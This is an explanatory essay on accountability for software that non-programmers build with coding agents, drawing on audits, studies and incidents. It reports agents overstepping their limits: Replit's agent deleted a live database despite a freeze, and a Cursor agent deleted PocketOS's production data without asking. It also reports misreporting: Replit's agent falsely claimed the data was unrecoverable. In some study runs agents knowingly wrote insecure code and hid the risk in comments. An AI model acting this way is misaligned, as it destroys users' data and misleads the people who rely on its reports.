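# Who is accountable for software when non-programmers direct AI agents to build it?

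## Who makes software now, and what does being accountable for it mean?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software from instructions in ordinary language. Making an application for strangers to use once required being a programmer or hiring one. Since late 2024, a shop owner or a sales manager has been able to describe an application to a coding agent, look at the result and release it the same day without reading any of the code. Like software written by professionals, some of these applications have defects, which are flaws that make them behave wrongly or unsafely. But the *builder*, the person who directs the agent, may have no way to spot them. When a defect hurts someone, the person who has to answer for it may not be someone who could have prevented it, though the two questions are easily confused.

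### From a sentence to a public application

The builder types a request, say for a website that takes bookings. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes what typically follows. A host program adds any earlier conversation, existing files and standing instructions that the AI model needs. The model uses all this to write a plan and then code. To act on the plan, it makes tool calls, which are requests for the host program to do things such as install a ready-made software package or query a database. The system then builds the program, runs tests and feeds any error messages back to the model, which revises the code and tries again.

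The builder does not need to follow any of this. On Lovable, a Swedish platform aimed at people who do not program, the builder works in a chat, looks at a preview and asks for changes. Release takes two clicks, according to Lovable's instructions, and the company hosts the result, so customers do not have to set up a server or choose a hosting provider. When a builder presses the publish button on Replit, another such platform, the company packages the application, supplies the computing resources, checks the release and connects a web address. Replit's paid plans started at $20 a month in August 2026, according to *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026).

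Lovable runs a quick safety scan between its two clicks, checking the database's access rules (which decide who may read which records), the outside packages the application relies on and connected services. By default, the findings do not block release. If critical ones remain in a project that uses Lovable's built-in database and login, the builder sees a dialog with three choices: review the findings, have the agent try to fix them, or "Publish anyway". Administrators can block release until someone has resolved the critical findings, and new Enterprise workspaces start with that block on. The strictest default therefore goes to the customers most likely to employ security staff already, while a person working alone can, by default, publish with critical findings unresolved.

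How much a human approves along the way varies. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete, where the programmer accepts each suggestion, to agents that start maintenance work on their own. The important step for a non-programmer is level 4, where the human stops approving individual actions and judges only the finished outcome. Some products now go further and take over part of the specification, which is everything the builder tells the agent about what the software must and must not do. With Missions, which Replit (2026) launched in November, the user states an outcome, a budget and some boundaries, answers questions about what would count as success, and leaves a group of agents to plan, build and test. Replit used Missions to build a platform for monitoring its applications in two days, within a budget of $3,000.

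### Two meanings of "vibe coding"

Much of the discussion uses the term "vibe coding", which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (O'Toole, 2025, *Word*, a note to a linguists' mailing list). Karpathy is an expert programmer, but he accepted every change the AI proposed without reading what had changed in the code, and he pasted error messages back in without comment. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

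*Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, reserves the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompt without looking at the code at all. When programmers have an AI write everything but still review the result, the article calls it agentic programming. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) uses a slightly looser definition, which requires only that review be minimal, and applies it to professionals and non-programmers alike.

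The broad use of "vibe coding" appeared within weeks. By late March 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing it as people who cannot code making apps and websites by writing prompts. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as humans and AI creating software together through natural-language dialogue, without specifying who reads what. Jha and colleagues also use the term broadly and note that Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025.

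The broad sense of "vibe coding" is nearly useless for questions of accountability. It covers both a professional who checked every line and a shop owner who could not have checked any, so it is unclear who is meant when someone says that "vibe coding is dangerous" or that vibe coders should answer for the damage. Under the narrow sense, we at least know that the builder accepted code without reading it, but not whether they could have read it.

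### How much of this software there is

Lovable launched in November 2024. *Lovable reached 8 million users in 1 year* (Hüseynzadə, 2025) reports that a year later its chief executive, Anton Osika, put its users at nearly 8 million. In August 2026 Lovable reported a total of more than 60 million projects. That November, Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company, wrote in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that users were creating 1.2 million new projects a week and that applications built there received more than a billion visits a month. A year earlier, Osika's figure had been 100,000 new products a day, or about 700,000 a week.

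All of these figures come from Lovable. When the company released an earlier batch in June 2026, The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* noted that nobody had independently audited them. A project becomes a public application only when its builder publishes it, and the totals do not separate published projects from abandoned ones. The visit figures are probably better evidence that people depend on this software, though they do not show how the traffic is divided among the applications.

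Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of builders describe their roles as non-technical and that nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry, some of them from healthcare. Some founders and designers can program, so the share of builders who cannot read code is presumably somewhat below 80%. More important for accountability, about eight in ten of the users surveyed intend to make money from what they build. Most of them therefore have customers in mind, whereas Karpathy was thinking of weekend projects, and *Vibe Coding* recommends the method for disposable software whose few users understand and accept the risks.

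### Three builders

A non-programmer who builds software alone has nobody to ask for help. To show what such a person can do, Lovable quotes Nico Wittenberg, who had the idea for a travel application 14 years ago, built it by himself on the platform, and now has users in more than 100 countries. When an application like that goes wrong, its maker may be stuck. Fawzy and colleagues analysed 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources by or about vibe coders. They found many who skipped testing or handed the checking back to the AI, and they single out people who can build a product but cannot debug it. Lovable's Osika said in late 2025 that people making sensitive applications, such as banking ones, must hire their own security experts (Dataconomy, 2025). That works for builders who recognise that their application needs an expert and can pay for one.

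An employee or manager inside a firm, by contrast, may have a colleague who could check the software. Whether anyone does depends on the route the software takes. Staff often find the tool on their own. In *Now you can have an agent navigate it*, Constantin (2026) reports remarks made in September 2026 by Fabian Hedin, Lovable's other co-founder. Hedin said that two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies use Lovable, frequently because staff found it themselves, and that these companies then come with thousands of applications and ask what to do about them. He also said that Deutsche Telekom has built more than 2,000 applications on the platform for uses that its work depends on. The other route goes through the firm's engineers. *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company* (McLachlan, 2026) describes a Replit product that lets a designer or a support lead ask for a change to the firm's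 main software in plain language. The agent makes and tests the change, and engineers decide whether it ships.

Office workers have made their own software before, especially in spreadsheets. In the 2000s, "no-code" platforms such as WordPress and Shopify let users assemble applications from prebuilt parts. As Meske and colleagues describe them, those platforms constrained what users could express. This constraint was also a protection, and Hedin acknowledged that no-code tools allowed more deterministic guardrails. A coding agent will attempt nearly anything the builder can put into words, including things the makers of a no-code platform would never have offered.

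The third builder is the professional who no longer reads the code. It is unclear how common this is. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Their main finding was that professionals control the agents rather than vibe code. Nine of the 13 were working within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change. But three who were working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and did not necessarily read what it wrote, though they watched its decisions and tested the output. Reading therefore lapsed on the tasks where it would have been hardest and where a professional most resembles a non-programmer. The sample is small and the observations are more than a year old. *Vibe Coding* describes a turning point in November, after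 which many programmers had AI write all their code. It says they still review that code, but Karpathy's post shows that an expert may choose not to.

### Four senses of "responsible"

"The builder is responsible" can mean at least four things.

1. The builder caused the defect: it exists because of something the builder did or left out.
2. The builder had the task of preventing it, because someone assigned that job or because it came with the position.
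3. The builder has to answer for it afterwards. This is accountability.
4. The builder is liable, which is to say that the law imposes a duty to compensate for the harm or to pay a penalty.

Accountability needs the most care, since people also use the word as general praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a good quality in an official or an organisation, and the mechanism is an arrangement under which someone can call them to account. A software company that describes its culture as accountable is claiming the virtue, but an injured customer wants a way to call the company to account.

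*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a mechanism. It is a relationship in which an *actor* has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote with European institutions in mind, but little in the definition is specific to them. The actor may be an individual or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional association or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

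Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He likewise does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. By the same reasoning, a tool maker (the company that supplies the coding agent or the platform) does not become accountable for generated code just by letting customers inspect every line.

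On Bovens's definition, a coding agent cannot be the accountable actor. It can cause a defect and produce an explanation when asked, but it is neither a person nor an organisation and has nothing to lose. A lone builder may have no forum to answer to until something goes wrong. An employee's manager can question the work at any time, but the first person to question Wittenberg might be a regulator or a claimant's lawyer.

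In an invented case from ordinary software, the four senses of responsibility plausibly belong to four different parties. A software company supplies a hospital with a payroll program. One of the company's programmers gets the overtime rule wrong, and the hospital underpays its nurses for three months. The programmer caused the defect. The company had assigned a tester to check overtime before release, but the tester skipped it. The hospital's finance director has to explain the error to the board and may lose the job over it. The hospital, as the nurses' employer, owes them the missing wages, even if it later recovers money from the supplier.

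None of the four guarantees that the person could have prevented the harm. The finance director probably could not have, and even the tester, who had the task, might have lacked the time or information to do it. Holding someone responsible is different from finding someone able to prevent the harm, and a rule can do one without the other.

Before coding agents, when software caused harm, a firm usually had to answer for it and pay. This was either the firm that supplied the software or the *operator*, the person or organisation that put it into use for others. Customers had contracts with the firm, the law in most countries makes employers liable for their employees' careless work, and regulators tend to pursue the organisation that runs a system. Individual programmers answered to their managers and seldom faced anyone outside the company, and software had no licensing body like the ones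 that can strike off a doctor. The firm could often be held accountable without establishing who had made which mistake, because it employed everyone who might have been responsible.

With a coding agent, the same person may describe, approve, release and run the software. Meske and colleagues list "responsibility gaps" among the risks of vibe coding. Whether there is a gap depends on what "responsible" means. For example, it may be clear who has to pay for a defect even though nobody had the task of preventing it.

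### The clinic

Suppose the manager of a physiotherapy clinic needs a booking site but cannot program. The manager describes the site to a coding agent one afternoon, tries the result in the preview, finds that it works and publishes it. Patients book appointments through the site, which also holds their records and sends them their exercise plans.

The site has two defects. The first is in the server, the computer that stores the records and responds to patients' browsers. Its code never checks who is asking, so it gives any patient's record to anyone who requests it. A defect like this, which lets someone read, change or control what they should not, is called a *vulnerability*. Outsiders find this one, and records leak. The second defect is in how the site matches plans to people. It sends one patient an exercise plan meant for somebody else, and she follows it and is injured.

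The manager is the builder and the clinic is the operator. The tool maker supplied the agent and hosts the site. No programmer, tester or security reviewer took part.

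## How often does software built this way fail, and who has borne the cost?

The clinic is invented, but many real applications have flaws like the one that leaked its records. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 public applications written almost entirely by AI and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them. In 64% of the applications, as on the clinic's site, some part of the code failed to check whether users were entitled to what they requested.

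### An audit of 200 applications

AI-built software carries no official label, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for the marks left by two products, Lovable and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after they removed trivial, very large and undocumented projects, along with tutorials. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first saved change, at least 90% of all saved changes and at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications. The median one had 8,254 lines of code and took just over eight days from the first saved change to the last.

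About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were live at a public address. The researchers drew 200 of these at random. Two AI agents, each working through two different sets of security instructions, read the code of every application in the sample and filed 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and discarding flaws that an AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether each one posed a real danger on the live site, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,287 that passed this check. They counted a vulnerability only when both judged that an outsider could exploit it, which left 1,186.

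The procedure seems to have missed little. Two security researchers who had no part in designing it reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new. The procedure also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application.

Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity and 9.36% as low. (These are shares of the vulnerabilities, not of the applications. The median affected application had six.) Three categories made up 60% of the total:

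- *Broken access control* (339 vulnerabilities): the application does not check whether a user may see or change what they ask for.
- *Injection* (199): the application treats text that a user supplies as instructions when it should treat it only as information.
- *Authentication failures* (176): the application does not properly establish who the user is. In one case the login never checked the password.

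The researchers attributed more than half of all the vulnerabilities to missing precautions that the user's request had not mentioned. Even the 15 smallest applications, with up to 5,000 lines, averaged about two vulnerabilities each. Those with more than 20,000 lines averaged twelve, but the smallest had almost four times as many per line.

Deng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities, and some of the applications may have had no users to harm. But the audit covered only security flaws, so it would not have included the clinic's mismatched exercise plans, a defect that could hurt someone without any attack on the site.

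The audit also doesn't show that AI-built software is worse than human-written software, since it has no human-written applications for comparison. The paper includes some reference rates from OWASP, which maintains a standard list of web security risks, and they are far lower. For broken access control, the OWASP rate is 3.74% of applications, against 64% in the audit. But Deng and colleagues say the two sets of figures differ too much in scope and method to compare directly. A search this intensive would presumably find more flaws in human-written applications too.

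The sample is also skewed, because it contains only open-source GitHub projects from users of two products. It excludes any business that keeps its code private, as the clinic probably would. Code can also be "90% written by AI" even if an expert checked every line and changed few of them, so the sample could include both such experts and people who could not have checked any of the code.

### Novices, programmers and newer models

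Deng and colleagues did not record how skilled the builders were, so their audit cannot show that novices do worse than programmers. Their separate results for Claude Code and Lovable offer one weak clue. Claude Code runs from a command line, which presumably attracts more programmers than Lovable's chat window does, yet vulnerabilities were similarly widespread in both groups and the common types ranked in much the same order.

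That might suggest that skill matters little, but I would not lean on it, and neither should the reader.

When nine in ten applications have at least one vulnerability, that measure leaves little room to detect a difference between the two products, which also differ in more than their users. A proper test would give novices and programmers the same agent and the same application to build, and audit the results. It would also have to let the programmers work as they normally do, since some of the professionals Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed did not necessarily read the code on unfamiliar tasks.

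Newer models clearly write better code, but there is less evidence that they produce safer applications. Deng and colleagues had agents redo 70 of the original tasks. A mid-range model repeated the vulnerability in 25.7% of runs, compared with 39.5% for a weaker model, but a stronger model did no better than the mid-range one. All three belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which is no longer the company's newest.

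Benchmarks of coding skill have moved towards measuring whether an experienced reviewer would accept the code. An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses automated tests to grade an AI's changes to existing software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, judged 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected many that passed the tests. But they were also strict with human-written code, approving only 68% of 47 changes that the projects had in fact accepted.

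*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built for the coding company Cognition around the maintainer's decision. The agent receives a real open-source project and one hard problem to fix. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the change must pass tests that the agent has not seen and meet a maintainer's written criteria on whether it behaves correctly, breaks nothing else and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

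On hard problems, even a leading model falls well short of satisfying maintainers every time. The score doesn't measure safety, because a change can fail merely for being clumsy or pass while containing a vulnerability. The score also comes from projects where a maintainer can refuse a bad change, and the clinic has no one who can do that.

### Records left open to strangers

Individual incidents are better evidence than failure rates of who suffers when a defect reaches the public, but the people who publicise them usually have a reason to do so, as rivals, security firms and angry customers do. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 all involve exposed or deleted data, and none involves physical injury.

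In the Lovable case, Supabase, an outside database company, stored the data, and its safety depended on the database's access rules. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, noticed that a Lovable-built site called Linkable was exposing about 500 users' email addresses. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications featured on Lovable's site. They found that 170 of them, about one in ten, let anyone see information about their users, including names and financial details. Some also leaked their builders' keys to paid AI services, so the builders could be billed for other people's use.

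Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, blamed the design for shifting the security burden to whoever implements the application. Lovable agreed that the burden lay there but denied that this was a flaw. The US government's vulnerability database marks the entry as disputed because, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Yet in April Lovable had told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". It also suggested a human security review for sensitive data, but a builder who believed the promise had little reason to pay for one.

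Lovable responded that spring with a security scan. According to Palmer's report, the scan checked only whether access rules were switched on, not whether they were correct, so a builder with faulty rules would have had no warning. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a later case in which an education application exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. The person who found the problem reported it to Lovable's support desk, which closed the ticket without responding.

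Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages, became famous within days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had supplied a vision of the technical architecture but had not written "a single line of code". On 31 January 2026 the security firm Wiz told him that strangers could read and alter the site's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million credentials for the agents' accounts. A news report carried by LexisNexis gives a lower figure, saying that the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners were exposed. Some of the messages contained keys to other companies' services, so the exposure reached beyond Moltbook.

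Schlicht's team closed the gaps in about three hours, while Wiz pointed out further ones. Wiz traced the problem to a single database setting, said little about Schlicht's part in it, and recommended that AI tools switch on the protection by default. Schlicht did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. The repair owed a lot to a security firm's interest in a famous site, and an obscure clinic probably couldn't count on the same help.

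The broadest survey of exposed applications comes from Red Access, an Israeli cybersecurity firm that was researching employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data to the* relays a different account of the research from WIRED, in which more than 5,000 applications had essentially no security controls and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data.

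Even 5,000 would be little more than 1% of the total, far below the 91% in the audit by Deng and colleagues. But Red Access counted data already in plain view, whereas the audit counted every flaw an outsider could use.

Employees had often published these applications without their company's oversight. The applications mostly exposed other people, such as hospital patients, schoolchildren and the customers of a British cabinet supplier. Axios itself confirmed several cases, including an application that showed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Some applications were no longer public a few days later, after the companies had heard about them.

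The platforms put the responsibility on their users. Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting with one click. Red Access replied, in effect, that applications on some of the tools were public unless the user changed the setting. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access had withheld the web addresses they needed to investigate.

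A year earlier, when the flaw was Lovable's, Masad had told Albergotti that novices could not be expected to audit security settings, and that a tool that makes release easy should make accidental exposure hard. That argument also applies to a public default, which makes accidental exposure easy. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, though, because a novice can understand a public-or-private switch more easily than a database rule.

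### Agents that deleted live data

In the other two cases, the damage came from what an agent did while building the software, not from a defect in the finished product. Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours in July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent. Accounts differ on how technical he was. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* calls him a venture capital investor, while Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) calls him a software engineer.

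Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it himself.

SaaStr half-accepted some of the blame, for never suspecting that the test and live versions shared one database. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never have been possible. Replit separated test databases from live ones and, according to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Lemkin had repeatedly given the right instruction, but nothing in the system enforced it, and only Replit could change that.

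PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run bookings and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent from the company Cursor working on a routine task in a test environment. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit an obstacle and, without asking, deleted the company's live data in nine seconds. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, drivers arrived to collect cars the next morning, a Saturday, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

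Crane blamed Cursor, whose agent had broken its safety rules, and Railway, the database host, which had let a single request delete everything without confirmation. As evidence, Crane quoted a "confession" that the agent wrote when asked for an explanation. Lemkin's experience with the false claim about recovery suggests that such a text is a poor guide to what went wrong. The case against Railway is stronger because Railway conceded much of it. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab admitted that its process for creating access tokens, the credentials that let a program act on a customer's account, had made it easy to grant more access than the work required. Railway recovered the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI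 agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Lack of skill does not obviously explain this failure. PocketOS is a software company, and Crane says it was paying for the most capable model and had written explicit safety rules. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours. The rental firms did much of the work during that time, though they had chosen neither the agent nor the host and presumably had no contract with either.

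## Are defects the fault of the person who wrote the instructions?

Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane had both told their agents what not to do. Other builders give vaguer instructions, and an old argument for blaming them when the software fails is "garbage in, garbage out". People usually credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an early IBM programmer. It reached a wider public in 1957 through a US newspaper article in which William Mellin, an Army specialist, explained that computers cannot think for themselves, so sloppy input leads to wrong output.

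For coding agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. The software follows the specification.
2. The builder controls the specification.
3. So the builder is at fault for defects in the software.

Whether this works depends on what went wrong with the instructions. There are three possibilities:

- *A wrong instruction.* The builder asks for something unsafe and gets it.
- *A missing instruction.* Safe software needs something that the builder never mentioned, such as a check on who may read a record. This is an *unstated requirement*.
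- *A sound instruction badly carried out.* The builder asks for the right thing and the agent does something else, as when Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's freeze.

The argument is strongest when an instruction is wrong. When an instruction is missing, the builder controlled the specification only in the sense that they typed it, and blaming them also requires assuming that they could have known what to ask for. When the agent fails to carry out a sound instruction, the argument's first premise is false.

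### Eight causes of vulnerabilities

Deng and colleagues, whose audit found vulnerabilities in nine out of ten applications, also tried to establish how each vulnerability arose. Two of the researchers separately read the faulty code, its change history and any surrounding comments, then merged their explanations into eight causes.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security requirement | 658 | 55.5% | A page displays text from outside without first making it harmless |
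| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 14.7% | "Encryption" that only rewrites login tokens in another alphabet |
| Protection added in some places only | 110 | 9.3% | A new check covers new functions but not 11 older ones |
| Repair that removes a safeguard | 100 | 8.4% | A login with a fixed password, added to get round an error |
| Step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | Database backups that the user unknowingly made public |
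| Forgotten task | 50 | 4.2% | A password check that never got past a "to do" note |
| Invented technical fact | 13 | 1.1% | A call to an encryption function that does not exist |
| Insecure instruction | 9 | 0.8% | An order to disguise a secret key with a simple cipher |

Wrong instructions account for only nine of the 1,186 cases. In one example, a file of standing instructions told the agent to protect the key to a paid AI service by shifting each character a place or two, so that the key would be safe to publish with the code. The agent did so, and anyone who read the code could recover the key.

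Nine is an undercount, because the researchers could recognise a wrong instruction only if it remained in the project's files or comments, and instructions typed into a chat rarely do. The missing chats presumably affect the largest category too. If a check is absent and the chat is gone, it is hard to tell whether the user never asked for the check or asked and didn't get it. Some of the 658 may therefore come from sound instructions that were carried out badly.

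The evidence against the agent is clearer where it had already identified the requirement. For example, an agent may protect new functions but leave 11 old ones open, or write itself a note to add the password check later and then forget. Partial protection and forgotten tasks account for 13.5% of the vulnerabilities, and it isn't clear that better initial instructions would have prevented them.

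Fault is harder to assign when a repair removes a safeguard. Karpathy's habit of pasting in error messages without comment amounts to telling the agent to make the error go away, and the quickest way to do that can be to remove the safeguard that caused it. Fault for demo-oriented design is also hard to assign, because the code rarely shows what the builder asked for. A builder who asked for a demonstration and then released it to the public was wrong to release it. If the builder asked for a working product and the agent supplied a demonstration, the agent did not carry out the instruction.

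A defect can also come from an instruction that the agent failed to give the user. In one case, an agent exported a database to backup files and assumed the user would keep them out of the public copy of the code. The user didn't know to do this, and the agent should have told them.

### Clear instructions that agents ignore

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs, which show some of what the code cannot. It covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. An AI model searched them for breakdowns, meaning points where the developer objected to what the agent had done. A second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 breakdowns.

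The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the breakdowns. The researchers traced 36.49% of the breakdowns to agents not following clear instructions and only 15.36% to vague or incomplete instructions. In a typical vague request, a developer asked for "pagination" and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. The researchers could not determine the cause of another 26.85% from the logs.

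These shares are rough. Two human experts agreed on the cause in only 65% of a test sample, and the AI model matched their final verdict in 72%.

Deng and colleagues blame missing instructions for more than half of the vulnerabilities in their study, so the two studies seem to disagree, most likely because their methods detect different problems. Developers object when an agent does something they told it not to do, but not when it omits a precaution they have never heard of. The logs therefore overstate ignored instructions relative to missing ones. They also come from developers, who notice more than a clinic manager would. Still, the logs show that coding agents regularly fail to follow instructions, even from people who know how to give them. Breakdowns per message fell over the period, which suggests that newer agents are better, although broken constraints made up a growing share of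 the breakdowns that remained.

### Does a better prompt help?

Builders often hear that they should write better prompts. Deng and colleagues tested several versions of this advice in the 70-task replay that also compared weaker and stronger models. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same function again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The baseline was the mid-range model with a short prompt like one a non-expert would write. Seven other set-ups each changed only the model, the prompt or the software around the model. They ran every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 1,680 runs.

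None of the prompts mentioned the security requirement at stake. The flaw returned in these shares of the runs:

| Set-up | Flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline: short, non-expert prompt | 25.7% |
| Prompt adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an add-on with security guidance | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
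| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

(The other two set-ups changed only the model.)

The prompt clearly matters, since changing it alone moved the rate from 11% to nearly 46%. But it doesn't fully determine the result. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical runs produced a mixture of safe and unsafe code, so a builder who got unsafe code in those cases could have got safe code from the same prompt.

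Surprisingly, detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the failure rate. The researchers concluded from the agents' records that a detailed specification made the agent follow instructions more literally and rely less on its own judgement about security. The experiment deliberately left out a requirement that a security engineer would have included, so the result doesn't mean that engineers should write vaguer prompts. It applies better to a builder who has borrowed technical language from a tutorial. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details that they do not fully understand.

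Asking for production-ready code takes a few words and no expertise. For tasks where the original flaw came from an unstated requirement, this request cut the flaw rate from 24.2% to 6.1%. But a builder would have had trouble guessing that this phrase works and that "review your changes", which sounds at least as careful, does almost nothing, so it would be odd to call someone negligent for picking the wrong one. A tool maker can test such phrases and add the ones that work to every request.

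All these rates come from tasks where an agent had already failed once, so they are useful for comparing set-ups but are a poor basis for estimating the risk in a new application.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent explicitly recognised the risk and produced the insecure code anyway. Often it added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem, and a builder who never opens the code won't see a comment in it. In these runs, the agent already had the knowledge that better instructions are supposed to supply.

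### Letting the agent ask

An agent could also ask for the missing information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second AI that played the client. It then had to build the software without further help, and it passed a task only if the software met every acceptance test.

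OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% after asking questions.

This is probably the best evidence for "garbage in, garbage out". With the same model and tasks, complete instructions raised the success rate from near zero to three in four. Even so, a quarter of the tasks failed when the instructions were complete.

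The simulated client had an advantage over the clinic manager, because it had a full list of requirements and a third AI checked its answers. Li and colleagues drew that list from conversations between real clients and freelancers. If neither the client nor the freelancer had mentioned or implied a precaution, it would presumably be missing from both the list and the tests.

But it is much easier to answer a question than to think of it. The manager may never have heard of access control, yet she would have said no at once if the agent had asked, "May one patient open another patient's record?" Thinking of that question takes specialist knowledge, and the agent is better placed than the manager to raise it.

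An agent that asked about everything would soon exhaust the builder's patience, and agents do ask about things that are irrelevant or that the user has already explained. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that chooses which questions to ask. It writes programs that assume different answers to a question, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. On a set of programming problems, it identified the necessary questions better than rival methods did with all four agents tested. To find the clinic's leak, the system would have to try the site as a stranger as well as a patient, because the missing check makes no difference to patients who use the site normally.

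In the SWE-Clar tests, the agents' instructions required them to clarify important details. In a commercial product, the tool maker decides how readily the agent asks questions. A builder whose agent never asked about a detail has a better excuse for the resulting defect than one who dismissed the question.

### Agreeing a specification first

Professionals have revived a more formal remedy called *spec-driven development*, in which the developer and the agent write a specification of the intended behaviour before the agent writes code from it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public projects on GitHub, and nearly all of those files were first saved in 2025 or later.

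*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) argues that vibe coding makes accountability ambiguous because developers sign off code they did not write. It argues that a written specification restores accountability by serving as a contract between people and agents, against which anyone can check the code. The paper presents this as a first step towards a consensus, not as a validated theory.

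The trouble with treating the specification as a contract is that an agent often drafts it. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, including 13 who used the tools but had not made one. Agents wrote most of the specifications, and most of the tool users read them only in part or had another agent review them. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, includes six in which an agent had saved every specification to the project. The students' requests for a specification had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". The students were not necessarily misusing the method, since GitHub's Spec Kit, one of the main tools, also has the agent write the draft and the developer review it.

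That weakens the second premise of the argument against the builder. Someone who approves a document after skimming it has only formal control over the specification. Having one agent write the specification, the code and the tests is also risky because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will still pass.

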